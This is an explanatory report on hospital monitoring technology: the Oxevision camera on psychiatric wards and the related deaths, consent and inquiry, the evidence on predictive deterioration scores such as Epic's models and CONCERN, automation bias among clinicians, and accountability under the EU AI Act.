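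Independent reviewers have been cautious. In 2024, Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of surveillance technology on psychiatric wards and considered them too different to combine. They found insufficient evidence that such technology improves safety or cuts costs. SQW reviewed 68 documents and interviewed 11 people for the Care Quality Commission, but much of its evidence came from people with a stake in the system or in a campaign against it. Most of the evidence on self-harm came from the single study that reported the 44% figure.

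Donnelly and Christodoulou concluded that the evidence offers "only limited and cautious support" for using Oxevision on psychiatric wards. They knew of no randomised trial on such wards, although one would be possible. Cozens has replied that the evidence should not be read as proof that the system is ineffective or unsafe. That is correct, but the same is true of almost any product that nobody has tested properly, and a lack of proof that the system fails is not a good enough reason for a hospital to put a camera in someone's bedroom.

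A useful trial would randomly assign wards to have the camera or not, and would record how often staff went to see each patient. Without that record, researchers couldn't tell whether the camera had added to in-person checks or replaced them.

### The deaths in Essex

Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died by suicide in 2021 on a ward run by Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust. Staff had not checked on her adequately and had muted her Oxevision monitor, according to Channel 4 News. The trust has apologised for failings in her care. It has also admitted to the inquiry that staff may have misused the monitoring systems in patients' bedrooms, as Pharmacy.biz reported.

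Sophie Alderman, 27, died by suicide in August 2022 while a patient at Rochford Hospital in Essex. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told LBC that Alderman's illness made her deeply uncomfortable with cameras and afraid of people spying on her. Smith said there was no clear record that her daughter had understood or agreed to the camera, and that its alert function "failed to protect her when it mattered most." This could mean that the system failed to detect the danger, or that it sent an alert and nobody went to her room, and each failure would need a different remedy.

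Channel 4 News counts four people who died and whose inquests mentioned Oxevision. UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, says that over two years, five patients of the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly while Oxevision was monitoring them. It is not possible to tell from these numbers whether the camera made deaths more or less likely, because psychiatric wards admit people at high risk and there is no comparison with similar wards without it.

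The individual cases say more about what can go wrong:

| Source of the failure | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The device | It misses a dangerous situation or displays the wrong reading | Better validation or a redesign |
| Staff | Someone mutes an alarm, or clears an alert without going to the room | Training, supervision and enough staff |
| The ward's rules | Nobody has made clear whether a look at the screen counts as a check | A written policy, with audits to see whether staff follow it |

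On the published account, Elise's death involved the second kind of failure. But the categories overlap. Staff could mute the monitor because someone designed it that way, and someone also decided whether a muted monitor needed a second check. Staff may also mute a monitor because it has given too many false alarms. Peter Mant, a lawyer for more than 70 families, described confusion among staff, patients and managers about the rules for using Oxevision. If he is right, blaming individual nurses would leave much of the problem unsolved.

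A hypothetical example shows the danger of substituting cameras for in-person checks. Suppose in-person checks would catch 80% of emergencies in time, and camera alerts would independently catch 80%. Together they would catch 96%, because both would miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If staff trust the camera and do fewer checks, so that the checks catch only 40%, the combined figure falls to 88%, which is still better than having no camera. But if someone then mutes the alarm, the ward catches only 40%, half as many as before it bought the system.

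This is why the loss of in-person checks could go unnoticed for a long time. While the camera was working, the ward might have fewer incidents than before, so managers would have little reason to worry about the missing checks until an alarm failed or somebody silenced it.

### What happens during an in-person check

Staff who open the door can check that a patient is in bed and breathing, as a camera can, but they can also ask the patient questions. Priya Singh, a solicitor for some of the families, told Channel 4 News that knowing a patient is moving around isn't enough, and that someone has to go in and ask whether they are distressed or want help.

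A patient's answers to a nurse are part of the assessment. The patient may say they are fine in a flat voice, avoid a topic they discussed freely yesterday, or mention a phone call that upset them. A nurse who knows the patient can notice the change and sit down to talk. Assessment and treatment are hard to separate here, because a patient who feels heard may be less distressed by the end of the conversation.

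Relational care matters even more on a psychiatric ward than in the earlier cases. A surgical patient can recover from low oxygen without liking the nurse, but on a psychiatric ward the relationship with staff is one of the treatments. Staff also often depend on patients to tell them about dangers that no sensor can measure.

In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto described four elements of good care: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and responsiveness to how the person receives the care. A camera can help with attentiveness because it may detect something at night when no nurse is in the room. But it can't take responsibility for the patient or adjust care to the patient's response.

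This suggests a test for what a hospital may delegate to a machine. A machine can probably do a task if nothing the patient says or does in response would change how staff carry it out. Counting the breaths of someone sleeping peacefully meets this test, but finding out whether someone feels safe does not. Many tasks fall in between, and the same task can differ between patients. Taking a pulse may be a trivial interruption for one patient but the only kind touch another receives that day.

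Many real checks fall short of the good check that the theory describes. A nurse with a clipboard and 18 patients may look through a panel in each door and tick a box. Removing the camera from that ward would not get staff talking with patients unless the ward also had enough staff and expected them to talk. But the camera could make a poor routine permanent, because once staff stop going into the rooms, the ward can more easily do without them.

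Managers at North East London NHS Foundation Trust asked its Relational Care Faculty to review Oxevision when they were considering a four-year renewal of the contract, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026). In July 2025, the reviewers recommended ending its use in all bedrooms. They found too little evidence that it achieved its aims, and legitimate concerns about its effect on therapeutic and personalised care. The trust has since withdrawn it from most wards.

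### The case for leaving patients undisturbed

Defenders of the camera reply that fewer interruptions are also a form of care. Staff who check a patient four times an hour make 32 checks in an eight-hour night. They may wake a patient who badly needs sleep when they open the door or shine a torch through a panel. According to Health Technology Wales, patients often describe these checks as intrusive and disruptive. When Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust planned its pilot, it also warned in its written procedure that observations could disturb sleep and harm the relationship between patients and staff.

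The argument that checks give nurses a chance to talk with patients is weakest for overnight bedroom checks, since few patients want to discuss their feelings every 15 minutes through the night. A camera might also feel less intrusive than a stranger at the door, particularly to a patient who has experienced violence. Relational care could improve if staff actually spend the time they save talking to patients during the day.

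A hospital could act on this argument and still keep the checks that matter most by using remote checks at night for low-risk patients who have agreed to them, and in-person visits during the day. At night, staff would still need to visit patients who had recently had a sedative and those awake at an unusual hour, who may be the ones most in need of someone to talk to.

Some patients in the Coventry study said the camera reassured them, while others found it frightening, and both views deserve equal weight. NSUN, a mental health network run by people with experience of using services, objects that patients who feel reassured often overestimate what the system can do. If a patient feels reassured because they believe a nurse is always watching, the hospital should correct that mistake. But some people may understand the system well and still prefer it to having a torch shone in their face.

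A woman whom Channel 4 News calls Loretta had worked in mental health for more than ten years and had raised concerns about consent when her employer introduced Oxevision. A year later she became ill and was detained in hospital. She says staff used the camera even though she refused consent. The shower room was the only place it couldn't film, so she moved her mattress there and slept under a shower that came on every couple of hours.

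The system was meant to protect sleep, but it made hers worse. Jill Archibald, a mental health nurse who gave expert evidence to the inquiry, noted that cameras can intensify paranoia and that some patients shouted at the device. Someone whose illness includes a fear of being watched may reasonably see a camera on the bedroom wall as proof that the fear is justified. Average results for sleep or safety would not show this harm if most other patients were content.

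### Consent and what the camera records

Trusts have followed very different rules on consent, as their evidence to the inquiry shows:

| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and places of safety, after withdrawing it from most wards | On by default |
| Oxford Health | Due to be in 25 of its 26 mental health wards by June 2026 | Off until the patient agrees, with exceptions |
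| East London | Seclusion areas on 13 wards | Not always sought, and patients can't opt out without clinicians' agreement |
| South London and Maudsley | None since 2022 | Not sought while it was in use |

Seclusion means keeping a patient who is a danger to others alone in a locked room. Places of safety are where the police bring people in crisis for assessment. East London argues that patients in seclusion are often too unwell to discuss consent meaningfully, and that waiting for such a discussion could delay monitoring and increase their distress.

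The camera is easier to justify in seclusion than in a bedroom, where the alternative is usually a nurse at the door. Without it, several staff may have to hold a secluded patient down to take a pulse, or they may take no vital signs at all. After its relational care review, North East London considered other options for seclusion rooms and decided to keep Oxevision in them, with tighter oversight. Its staff still have to watch for signs of illness that the camera can't detect.

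Practice has moved towards asking for patients' consent before using cameras in their bedrooms. North East London's original procedure required staff to inform patients but not to get their consent. NHS England wrote to mental health providers about these systems on 7 September 2023, and a version of the trust's procedure dated six weeks later kept the camera off by default and required patients to opt in. The timing suggests the letter had some effect, though the trust's approach was already changing. East London also reviewed its practice after the letter and concluded that it was following its own rules on seclusion.

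A detained patient's formal consent to camera monitoring may not be freely given. The patient depends on staff for leave, visits and eventually discharge, and may worry that refusing will look like a symptom. The North East London reviewers found little evidence that consent there had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. A fair procedure would let patients refuse without giving a reason, change their minds later, and choose a real alternative, such as an in-person check.

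Opt-in consent also weakens the financial case. If half the patients decline, the trust loses about half of any benefit but may still pay the full licence fee. Donnelly and Christodoulou had not seen the contracts and couldn't say how the fee works. A trust that needs high take-up to justify its spending has a reason to press patients to agree.

Patients also need to know what they are agreeing to. Staff see only 15 seconds of video at a time, which could suggest that the camera is otherwise off. NSUN reports that on 13 October 2025, LIO conceded to the inquiry for the first time that its systems record. East London staff can request recordings when they review an incident. Stop Oxevision also told the inquiry that video from Oxevision cameras had been used in research that the Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethics of such research in England, had deemed unethical.

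Some hospitals had trouble getting clear answers from the company. Oxford Health recorded after its pilot that there had been "a need for greater transparency and openness from the supplier" from the start. It had suspended testing twice, once until the company gave assurances about governance and security. It later installed the system in more wards.

### Rulings, investigations and the Lampard Inquiry

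In a 2023 report that NSUN quotes, the Chief Inspector of Prisons called routine use of the system "intrusive and unnecessary". The Care Quality Commission's reviewers recognised that it could improve sleep and safety, but warned that staff who relied on it too much could slip into unsafe practices. They suggested that the Commission expand its surveillance policy to cover these cameras, or write a separate one.

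In March 2026, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the NHS in England, ruled on the case of a patient known as Miss B. According to Stop Oxevision, the ombudsman ordered the Essex trust to compensate her for failings in its use of Oxevision and to change its policy. The trust then held a rapid review, which identified the options of pausing the system or keeping it with immediate controls. The trust chose to leave the cameras off unless a patient gives informed consent. A year earlier, the trust's review of consent had offered "limited assurance".

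The ruling is relevant to other patients because the ombudsman found that the way the hospital used the camera was itself a failing, so Miss B didn't have to show that the device had given a wrong reading. But a decision about one complaint can't establish whether the system reduces self-harm, and it doesn't bind other trusts.

Lawyers for Stop Oxevision asked the Information Commissioner's Office to investigate whether the system collects, uses and stores patients' data lawfully, and the office opened an investigation in 2026. The Information Commission replaced the office on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*, and presumably inherited the case. Data protection law does not determine whether a nurse should have gone to a patient's room.

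The Lampard Inquiry has the broadest remit. It heard from Stop Oxevision in May 2025, and from the campaigners, LIO and the Essex trust that October. In December, lawyers for families and campaigners asked its chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, to recommend before her final report that the trust stop using Oxevision in bedrooms within three months. The July 2026 hearings covered observation more generally, with evidence from staff, families, other trusts and independent experts.

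More hearings began on 5 October 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) relays a BBC report in which Lampard promised interim recommendations if she found problems that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". She expected any recommendations to cover resuscitation and monitoring technology, and said neither issue was specific to Essex.

At these hearings, Brenda Campbell, a barrister for some of the families, asked for an end to the system's use in psychiatric bedrooms across England and said that no regulator had accepted responsibility for it. NSUN's *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* calls for an immediate end to its use in all settings, which would include seclusion. Cozens defended the system, saying it had helped staff intervene in critical incidents. UA.News reported that Lampard was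 still considering interim recommendations after this evidence, and a web search found no report that she had issued any.

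## Software that predicts deterioration, and the nurse's own judgement

NEWS2 converts vital signs into points using a chart that a committee agreed on. To build a predictive score, developers instead take the records of many former patients, mark those who died, had a cardiac arrest or went unexpectedly to intensive care, and use a program to find the combination of data that best separates them from the rest. Hospitals then apply that combination to current patients.

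A points chart produces a whole number, which is not a direct estimate of risk, as *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* points out. A predictive model can produce a probability. Here is an invented one that uses only breathing rate and pulse:

L = −5 + 0.08 × (breathing rate − 16) + 0.03 × (pulse − 80)

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

For a patient with a pulse of 112 who takes 25 breaths a minute, L is −3.32 and the risk is 3.5%. At 44 breaths a minute, L is −1.80 and the risk is 14%. NEWS2 gives both breathing rates 3 points, and the Copenhagen nurses complained about this lack of distinction.

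Predictive models reflect the habits of the hospitals that supplied the records. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, but it existed because doctors had sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that treated such patients as low risk would have withheld the care that kept them alive.

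### Epic's deterioration and sepsis models

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic record systems to hospitals, supplies one model that predicts general deterioration and another that predicts sepsis. The first, the Epic Deterioration Index, updates every 15 minutes. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a 2021 comparison from Michigan, the company had not published details of the index's structure or training.

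*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. NEWS2, which nurses can add up on paper, reached 0.831, slightly better than Epic's machine-learning index at 0.808. Another machine-learning score, eCART, reached 0.895.

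The difference between the two machine-learning scores matters more on a ward. The researchers set each score to detect as many deteriorations as a NEWS of 5. At that setting, 6.3% of patients above Epic's threshold deteriorated, compared with 17.3% for eCART. Staff would have to assess about 16 patients flagged by Epic's index to find one who deteriorates, and about 6 flagged by eCART. Two of the researchers, Dana Edelson and Matthew Churpek, had developed eCART, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

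In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

A later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), suggests why the developer's figures looked better. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted. This fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the test for infection in the blood, it was 53%, hardly better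 than chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data that existed because clinicians already suspected sepsis.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan results therefore don't show how well the newer version works, and good results at one hospital wouldn't guarantee good results at another.

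### How CONCERN uses nurses' records

Clinicians' suspicion spoiled the test of Epic's sepsis model, but it can also be useful information. A group led by Sarah Rossetti, a nursing and informatics researcher at Columbia University, deliberately built a warning score on it. The score, CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), is based on how often and when nurses enter data, rather than on the values they enter (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021, *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*).

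The 2021 version counted 15 kinds of action over the previous 12 hours, including measuring each vital sign, adding a comment to a reading, giving a drug prescribed for use "as needed", and withholding a scheduled one. For each kind of action, it kept separate counts for common and uncommon times of day. It also searched nursing notes for 21 topics, such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or general concern. It then produced a green, yellow or red score.

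Suppose a patient's observations are due at 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but the nurse also records oxygen saturation at 1, 2.30 and 4 a.m. It is 95% each time, and the nurse adds a comment about turning up the oxygen twice to keep it there. NEWS2 gives the patient 1 point for saturation and 2 for being on oxygen, whether the flow is 2 litres a minute or 10, so the nurse would be right to distrust the steady score. CONCERN counts the three entries at unusual hours and the comment. Nurses told the researchers that they write such comments to alert doctors when a normal reading depends on more and more oxygen.

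In records from two large American hospitals, the hazard, or moment-to-moment risk, of a serious event was about 13 times as high for patients with a red CONCERN score as for those with a green one. When the researchers put CONCERN and two ordinary warning scores into one model, a red CONCERN score was still associated with 6.7 times the hazard, compared with 1.6 times for a high NEWS. They calculated that a red CONCERN score 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high NEWS 6 hours before.

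Part of this success is circular. The "serious events" included calls to the rapid response team and unplanned transfers to intensive care, as well as deaths, cardiac arrests and sepsis. Nurses who are worried about a patient take more readings and also call the team, so the software was partly predicting what the nurses would do.

CONCERN is better understood as a way of passing on a nurse's worry than as a substitute for it. Rossetti and colleagues write that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk, and that the score makes this concern visible to everyone else. The 42-hour difference therefore does not mean that the software discovers illness two days before anyone else. Nurses' comments in the record can go unread, and on the Copenhagen wards many patients with very high scores never saw a senior doctor.

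### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues published a randomised trial of CONCERN in Nature Medicine in April 2025. The trial ran for a year in 74 units of two American health systems and covered 60,893 hospital encounters. The researchers randomised units instead of patients. Staff in the CONCERN units saw an hourly score in the patient's record and could click on it for the reasons. The nurse researcher Kelly Gleason notes in CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that the system didn't interrupt staff with alerts they had to dismiss.

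| Outcome | Result with CONCERN, compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.55% of patients against 0.95%; adjusted hazard 36% lower (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%) |
| Length of stay | 4% shorter (1% to 7%), after a correction |
| Sepsis | Risk 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | About 25% more likely |

NEJM Journal Watch reported that the death rate was 0.40 percentage points lower with the software, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. If the two groups were about the same size, roughly 170 patients died with the software and 290 without it. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the software might not save as many lives elsewhere.

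The reported effect of CONCERN on length of stay shrank after publication. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* said that the system had shortened the average stay by more than half a day. A correction followed in 2026, and Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, give the corrected ratio as 0.96. This is a reduction of about five hours for a patient who would otherwise stay five days.

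The sepsis result also deserves less weight than the result for deaths. The summary of the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists five outcomes the researchers hoped to reduce, and sepsis is not among them. The 7.5% reduction in sepsis is too small to explain much of the 36% reduction in deaths. Earlier treatment of patients who already had sepsis, or better care for patients with other illnesses, could explain more of it.

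The researchers had hoped to reduce unplanned transfers to intensive care, but transfers increased. Since fewer patients died, staff most likely moved some patients sooner. At Wake Forest, Rowland and colleagues counted fewer transfers as a benefit of wearable monitors. Both interpretations can be right, because a transfer may mean that the ward failed to prevent a crisis or that it responded early to one. But if researchers can explain either a rise or a fall as a success, they should not rely on transfers alone. More transfers also require more beds. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for doctors, advised hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting the system.

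Earlier trials give some reason for caution about how much predictive alerts help. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes a 2013 trial with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The alerts were good at identifying patients who would die or go to intensive care, but sending the alerts to a nurse manager improved neither outcome. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) tested sending alerts directly to the rapid response team. The trial had 571 patients, and 17.8% of those in the alert group went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those in the group without alerts.

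Yin and colleagues pooled the trials of predictive models on general wards and estimated the odds of death at 1.22 times those under standard care, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 2.31, which is compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm. The estimate comes from two trials, and in one of them clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds where the score was displayed. It excludes CONCERN because that trial mixed general wards with intensive care and gave no separate result for the wards.

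The trial compared the whole CONCERN system with usual care, so it can't establish whether CONCERN succeeded where the others failed because it uses nurses' judgement. A conventional score with the same display and staff training might have achieved part of the benefit. To find out, researchers would have to randomise units to CONCERN's score or a conventional one and keep everything else the same.

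### What happens if machines take every reading

CONCERN relies on extra observations as a sign that a nurse is worried. Taking a set by hand takes about five minutes, so a nurse who takes an extra set at 3 a.m. usually has a reason. Wearables and cameras are designed to remove that work. When a machine takes readings from every patient every minute, an extra reading no longer indicates that a nurse is worried.

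Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate within a day. At night, nurses take an extra reading from 40% of those patients and from 8% of the others. The patients with an extra reading then include 8 who will deteriorate and about 78 who won't, so having one raises a patient's estimated risk from 2% to about 9%. If all 1,000 patients wear a sensor that records through the night, every patient has extra readings, and having them no longer raises the estimate above 2%.

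A model trained on manual records could also go wrong in a way that staff would be slow to notice. It may make nearly every patient look worrying if it counts the sensor's entries, or safe if it leaves them out and nurses have stopped taking manual readings. The second error is more dangerous because staff would have no reason to complain about scores that show patients as safe.

All of this is an inference, because the CONCERN trial compared units with and without the software, not manual with automatic measurement. The software would also keep part of its signal, because a nurse could still write notes, give extra drugs or withhold them.

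Rossetti and colleagues expect automatic data to reduce manual entries, but they think nurses will add more comments to the readings, and they plan to adapt the model as habits change. Nurses may comment more. However, the study found that comments on breathing rate were a consistently strong signal, and breathing rate was the one vital sign staff still measured by hand in patients not on ventilators. Patches and cameras now measure it too, so a nurse who no longer counts breaths has one less chance to notice something worth a comment.

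The deeper problem is that nurses become worried about a patient partly through taking the readings themselves. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* (Gardenier, Cramer and van Est, 2025) analyses interviews with 11 nurses on a Dutch heart surgery ward where researchers were testing a camera that measures pulse and breathing. The nurses were mostly positive about the camera, but said that going round three times a day to take vital signs let them see and talk to each patient, which they used to judge how the patient was doing. Many feared that staff would start to skip patients who needed no other care and didn't ask for help.

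These were expectations about a device still under development, so they can't show what nurses would do once it was in routine use. Some of the nurses thought little would change, because they would still visit to dress wounds or answer requests. If the fear is justified, though, automation would not only erase the record of nurses' concern but also keep them from becoming concerned about some patients at all.

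A hospital could protect some of the signal by labelling each reading as manual or automatic, so that software can count the two separately, and by retraining the model after introducing any new monitor. It could also let nurses record their worry directly.

### How far to trust a nurse's worry

In a study at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, nurses rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, and again whenever it changed (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019, *The fifth vital sign?*). The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts on four medical and surgical units. Reviewers later confirmed 77% of the suspected deteriorations. A rating above 2 was associated with about 18 times the odds of a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

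A worry rating above 2 is a strong signal, but transfers are rare. If one shift in 200 is followed by a transfer, a rating above 2 raises the risk from 0.5% to about 8%, so more than nine in ten of these ratings would still be followed by a day without a transfer. Wearable monitors produce false alarms for the same reason. But a nurse can respond to mild worry by checking the patient again an hour later, without calling anyone.

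The messages that staff send each other carry similar information. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* tested software on the text of pages, such as a request for a doctor to see a patient with tremors. The software predicted deterioration within three hours with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the best existing score the researchers tested. This signal would still be available if vital signs were measured automatically, because it doesn't depend on who takes the readings. But it comes late, since a nurse who sends such a page has already decided to ask for help.

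Clinical judgement can also fail badly. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax et al., 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in California, where nurses sort arriving patients into five levels of urgency. Nurses had put only 66% of the patients who later needed stabilising treatment in the top two levels. They were also more likely to underestimate the urgency of Black patients' conditions. Triage nurses have less time than ward nurses and usually know the patient less well, but these nurses were trained and had a structured scale to guide them.

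Errors like these could pass into a score such as CONCERN. If nurses check less often on patients who don't speak their language, the software will record less concern about them, and a green score will make neglected patients appear to be well. Rossetti and colleagues say they corrected the score for demographic biases. A correction based on past records can't account for every group or ward, so hospitals would need to compare missed deteriorations between groups of their own patients.

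*Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* (Nielsen and colleagues, 2022), a trial at Danish hospitals, compared a standard score with a version that nurses could raise or lower according to their own assessment. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, so the adjustments showed no clear benefit or harm on average, although they may have saved or harmed individual patients. The result still gives reason to doubt that either the score or the nurse's judgement should always take precedence.

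### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Hospitals usually answer worries about predictive software by promising that a clinician will make the final decision. This protects patients only if clinicians notice when the software is wrong. Researchers can test whether they do by deliberately giving them false advice.

In an early experiment, reported in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) asked junior doctors to interpret ten electrocardiograms (heart tracings) with and without a computer's interpretation. Seeing a correct interpretation raised the doctors' accuracy from 53% to 68%, but when the interpretation was wrong, seeing it raised the rate at which they made the same mistake as the computer from 35% to 68%.

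Nurses have shown the same pattern with software that predicts emergencies. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses the records of ten past patients. The software helped participants recognise emergencies when its predictions were most accurate, but made them worse at it when its predictions were most misleading. Most participants were students, so the results are weaker evidence about nurses with 20 years on a ward.

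Explaining the software's answers may not protect clinicians from its mistakes, even though seeing its reasons should help them spot bad ones. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, using deliberately flawed models, such as one that treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. Clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own. The flawed advice lowered this by 11 percentage points, or by 9 points if an image showed which part of the X-ray the model had relied on. This two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

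Training does not reliably solve the problem either. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Half could consult correct advice from a chatbot on six written cases. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Average accuracy was 85% with the correct advice and 73% with the flawed advice.

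All these experiments used past or invented cases, so no patient was at risk. Clinicians on a real ward might be more careful, and they can also go and look at the patient, which a written case doesn't allow. But the researchers included many wrong answers, and a nurse whose software has been right for months has less reason to doubt it than a doctor who sees three wrong answers in six. The experiments also mostly tested false statements, and a missing alert may be harder to question because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to check.

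### What a real review requires

Whatever the law requires of human oversight, a review can only catch errors if the reviewer is in a position to disagree.

Checking each warning at the bedside takes time. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports that 9% of a recent machine-learning score's warnings were correct at the moderate-risk threshold, so a nurse would have to make about 11 checks to find one deteriorating patient. At five minutes per check, this would take nearly an hour. If the hospital hasn't set aside that time, nurses will have to clear some warnings without seeing the patient.

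The reviewer also needs information that didn't come from the software. A nurse can get it by examining the patient before looking at the score, just as they might take a manual blood pressure before looking at the automatic one. Independence is harder to achieve with CONCERN because its score is built from the nurse's own entries. A doctor who hears that a nurse is worried and then sees a red score may think that two sources agree, when the score may only reflect the nurse's concern.

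The reverse mistake, a green score for a very sick patient, could do more harm. Gleason points out that the busier a shift gets, the longer staff may wait before entering readings. A nurse who has spent an hour at such a patient's bedside may not have entered any, so the score stays green. If the nurse then calls a doctor, who checks the screen and decides the visit can wait, the software has undermined the nurse's warning when it was meant to reinforce it. Hospitals should tell doctors in writing that a green score is never a reason to refuse to come.

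Competence is the condition for oversight most at risk from automation, especially among newly qualified nurses, who may have had little practice without the software. A hospital could pair them with experienced colleagues for their first few months.

A nurse who sees that the software is wrong may still lack the authority to act on that judgement. Under NEWS2, a clinician's concern overrides the score, and a hospital that buys predictive software needs an equally clear rule. Nurses should be able to call the rapid response team when the score is low, and to decide against calling it when the score is high, without having to justify themselves to a manager each time. If staff have to write an explanation only when they disagree with the software, they will learn to agree with it.

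Finally, people need to find out whether their judgements were right. Suppose doctors on a ward dismiss 100 warnings in a month, and 3 of those patients deteriorate within a day. If only 1 in 100 patients who had no warning deteriorated, the dismissed warnings still identified patients at three times that risk.

Warnings that staff act on are harder to judge, because when a patient recovers after treatment, nobody can tell whether they would have been fine without it. Gleason also raises this question, and the same problem arises with a caesarean after an alarming trace. A hospital therefore can't rely on its log of warnings alone, and should also examine every serious deterioration for which the software gave no warning.

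Simulation can fill some of the gap, as it can for manual blood pressure. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and software together, on cases where the software does well, moderately and badly. A ward could do this once or twice a year with a few old records, including one in which a very sick patient has a green score, and count how many nurses still call for help.

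## Who is accountable: the law in the EU, the US and the UK

When a monitored patient deteriorates and nobody responds, accountability covers who should have acted, who has to explain what happened, and who has to compensate the patient or family. These are often different people or organisations. For example, a nurse may have had the duty to go to the bedside, while the hospital answers to the regulator and its insurer pays the compensation.

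The maker of a monitor has to design it safely, look out for faults after selling it and warn users about them. If a fault harms someone, the maker may have to disclose its records and pay compensation. The hospital chooses the monitor, staffs the ward and decides who may mute an alarm. It usually pays for its employees' mistakes as well as its own.

The supervising clinician, often a senior doctor, decides how closely staff should watch a patient and has to respond when a colleague calls. The bedside nurse has to notice, check and escalate problems. Nurses seldom pay damages themselves, but they can lose their registration and, in extreme cases, face prosecution.

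### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides responsibility between the "provider", which makes an AI system, and the "deployer", which uses it under its own authority. On a ward, the deployer is normally the hospital, not the nurse. The main duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.

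The EU AI Act requires a system to halt in a safe state when it is stopped. A stop button is an awkward safeguard for a patient monitor because silencing the monitor removes the protection it provides, whereas stopping an industrial robot usually makes it harmless. A maker could meet the requirement by having the mute expire after two minutes or by sending the alert to a second nurse.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A nurse with twice the planned number of patients arguably lacks that support. The hospital could reply that the same article, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. No court has had to settle this, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

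Hospitals must also monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. Regulators can fine hospitals that break these rules, but none of the money goes to the patient. The Act's right to an explanation of an AI-assisted decision does not help the patient either, because it applies to a separate list of uses and not to medical devices as such.

### Which monitors are high-risk

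According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU AI Act treats AI in medical technology as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the product before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for software that monitors vital functions. To be high-risk, the software must also count as AI, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. The Act's recitals exclude programs that only follow rules written by people.

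No regulator has ruled on the devices below, but the text suggests the following:

| Device | AI under the Act? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic cuff with a fixed formula | Probably not | No |
| NEWS2 calculator | No | No |
| Wearable whose software has learned to filter out false alarms | Yes | Yes, if a faulty filter could endanger patients |
| Camera that estimates pulse and breathing with a trained model | Yes | Yes |
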